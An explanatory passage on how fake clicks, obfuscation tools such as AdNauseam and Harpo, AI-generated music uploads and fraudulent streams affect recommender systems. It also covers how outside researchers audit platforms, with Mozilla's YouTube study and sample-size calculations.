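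An account that uses AdNauseam is easy to spot, because it clicks on nearly all the adverts it is shown and people click on very few. The clicks are also not random, because the advertising system chooses adverts to suit the profile it already has. If 60% of the adverts shown to a keen cyclist are for bicycles, 60% of the automatic clicks will be on bicycle adverts, which confirms the profile. Google removed the extension from its Chrome store in 2017, but *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that AdNauseam's designers had tested it and found that Google's advertising system accepted at least some of the clicks as genuine.

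Noise can change an advertising profile more if a program chooses it for that purpose. In *Harpo*, Zhang, Psounis and colleagues (2022) trained a program to choose which web pages to visit between a user's real visits, using feedback on how profiling systems responded. More than 40% of the interests those systems then assigned were wrong. Harpo was up to 16 times as effective as existing tools, including AdNauseam, for the same amount of extra browsing. Yu and colleagues found that optimised updates had a similar advantage over random noise in federated recommenders.

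These tests all concern one person's profile, and none measured whether fake clicks change what other people see. A wrong profile gives that person irrelevant adverts, but it affects what others see only if the platform also trains its shared models on the fake clicks and enough users send them.

### A third of the uploads and little of the listening

AI-generated music floods streaming services with new items rather than with clicks or ratings. The streaming service Deezer, which uses software to detect such tracks, counted about 10,000 a day in January 2025, or 10% of new uploads. By November 2025 it counted more than 50,000 a day, or 34%. But these tracks received only about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those streams to be fraudulent, typically bots playing a track to collect royalties. Genuine plays of these tracks may therefore have been as low as 0.15% of all streams.

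The two shares are not directly comparable, because uploads are all new and listeners mostly play older music. Suppose tracks uploaded in the past year receive 5% of all streams. If AI tracks had been played in proportion to their share of recent uploads, they would have received about 1.7% of all streams. The measured 0.5% is about a third of that, and 0.15% is less than a tenth.

Collaborative filtering partly explains the gap. It recommends tracks based on who has listened to them, so it has no basis for suggesting a track that nobody has played, and a million such tracks can sit in the catalogue with little effect. Deezer also labels the tracks it detects and excludes them from its automatic recommendations. The low figure therefore reflects a defended system, and a service without such detection might see more listening.

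The fraudulent streams are the greater risk to a recommender because they look like evidence that people enjoy the music. They also favour particular tracks, so they would not cancel out. A human musician with a few hundred real plays could lose a place in recommendations to a track with thousands of fake ones, even if total listening to AI music stayed negligible.

### Measuring a platform from outside

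Deezer can count its own uploads and streams. Outsiders have to collect data in other ways, and each method has a different blind spot.

In data donation, volunteers install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or download their own records and pass them on. This captures what real people see, but volunteers are rarely typical users. Researchers can avoid that problem by using scripted test accounts. One account might watch only cookery videos, while another watches the same videos and also clicks at random. The researchers control the input exactly, but these accounts lack the long, varied histories of real people, and a platform may detect them.

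*Does This Button Work?* (2022), a Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube's user controls, combined donated data with an experiment. It covered 22,722 volunteers and more than 500 million recommendations. Mozilla's extension added a button to videos for stopping similar recommendations, and Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups in which the button did different things. Depending on the group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, it sent nothing.

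| What the button sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Because assignment was random, these differences are good evidence that the controls had some effect in 2022, though it was weak. YouTube may have changed its system in the years since.

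The same design would miss an effect on aggregate behaviour. Suppose a million people pressed the buttons at random and made YouTube's shared model worse for everyone. The control group would get worse recommendations too, so the difference between the groups would be zero. To find such an effect, researchers need a comparison group that the campaign did not affect, such as a region where it did not operate or a set of similar items it did not target. If the songs in a campaign rise from 2.0% to 2.4% of recommendations while matching songs rise from 2.0% to 2.3%, the best estimate of the campaign's effect is 0.1 points, though its accuracy depends on how well the songs are matched.

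### How many recommendations it takes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a campaign has raised one kind of video from a share p₁ of recommendations to a share p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent recommendations.

| Rise to be detected | Independent recommendations per group |
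|---|---|
| 2.0% to 4.0% | 1,100 |
| 2.0% to 2.5% | 14,000 |
| 2.0% to 2.1% | 320,000 |
| 2.0% to 2.01% | 31 million |

Recommendations to the same person are far from independent, since someone who likes cookery videos will see many of them, so even Mozilla's 500 million recommendations may not be enough for all of these. With 100 recommendations per person and a correlation of 0.05 between any two of them, the earlier formula for correlated errors makes the required number about six times as large. Detecting the rise from 2.0% to 2.1% then takes about 1.9 million recommendations per group, from 19,000 people. Recording unlimited recommendations from each person would only reduce this to about 16,000 people per group, and Mozilla had too few volunteers for two groups of that size. Test accounts that run the same script are even more alike, so 1,000 of them may provide little more information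 than a few dozen people.

A rise of 0.1 percentage points is hard to detect but can still matter. If a billion people each see 100 recommendations a day, it amounts to 100 million extra recommendations daily, which is a large audience for a small group of musicians or a disputed medical claim.

When an audit finds no difference, the useful result is the range of effects it can exclude. Suppose researchers collect 10,000 independent recommendations in each group and find 200 of the relevant kind in each. The estimated effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.4. The campaign could have increased such recommendations by a fifth without the audit detecting it. Similarly, if a chatbot repeats a false claim in none of 1,000 independent answers, its true rate could still be about 0.3%.

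The timing of an audit can also hide a campaign's effect. An audit in the month of the campaign may come before the next training run, and one a year later may come after the operator has repaired the damage. Auditors also have to ask about particular subjects, since an average across subjects can hide a change in one.

Auditors who test many subjects can mistake chance variation for an effect. If they test 200 subjects at the 5% level and the campaign has had no effect, they should still expect about ten apparent changes. They can separate most of these false alarms from real effects by choosing the subjects in advance or repeating the test on new data. A screenshot of a single strange answer is weaker evidence because it has had neither check.
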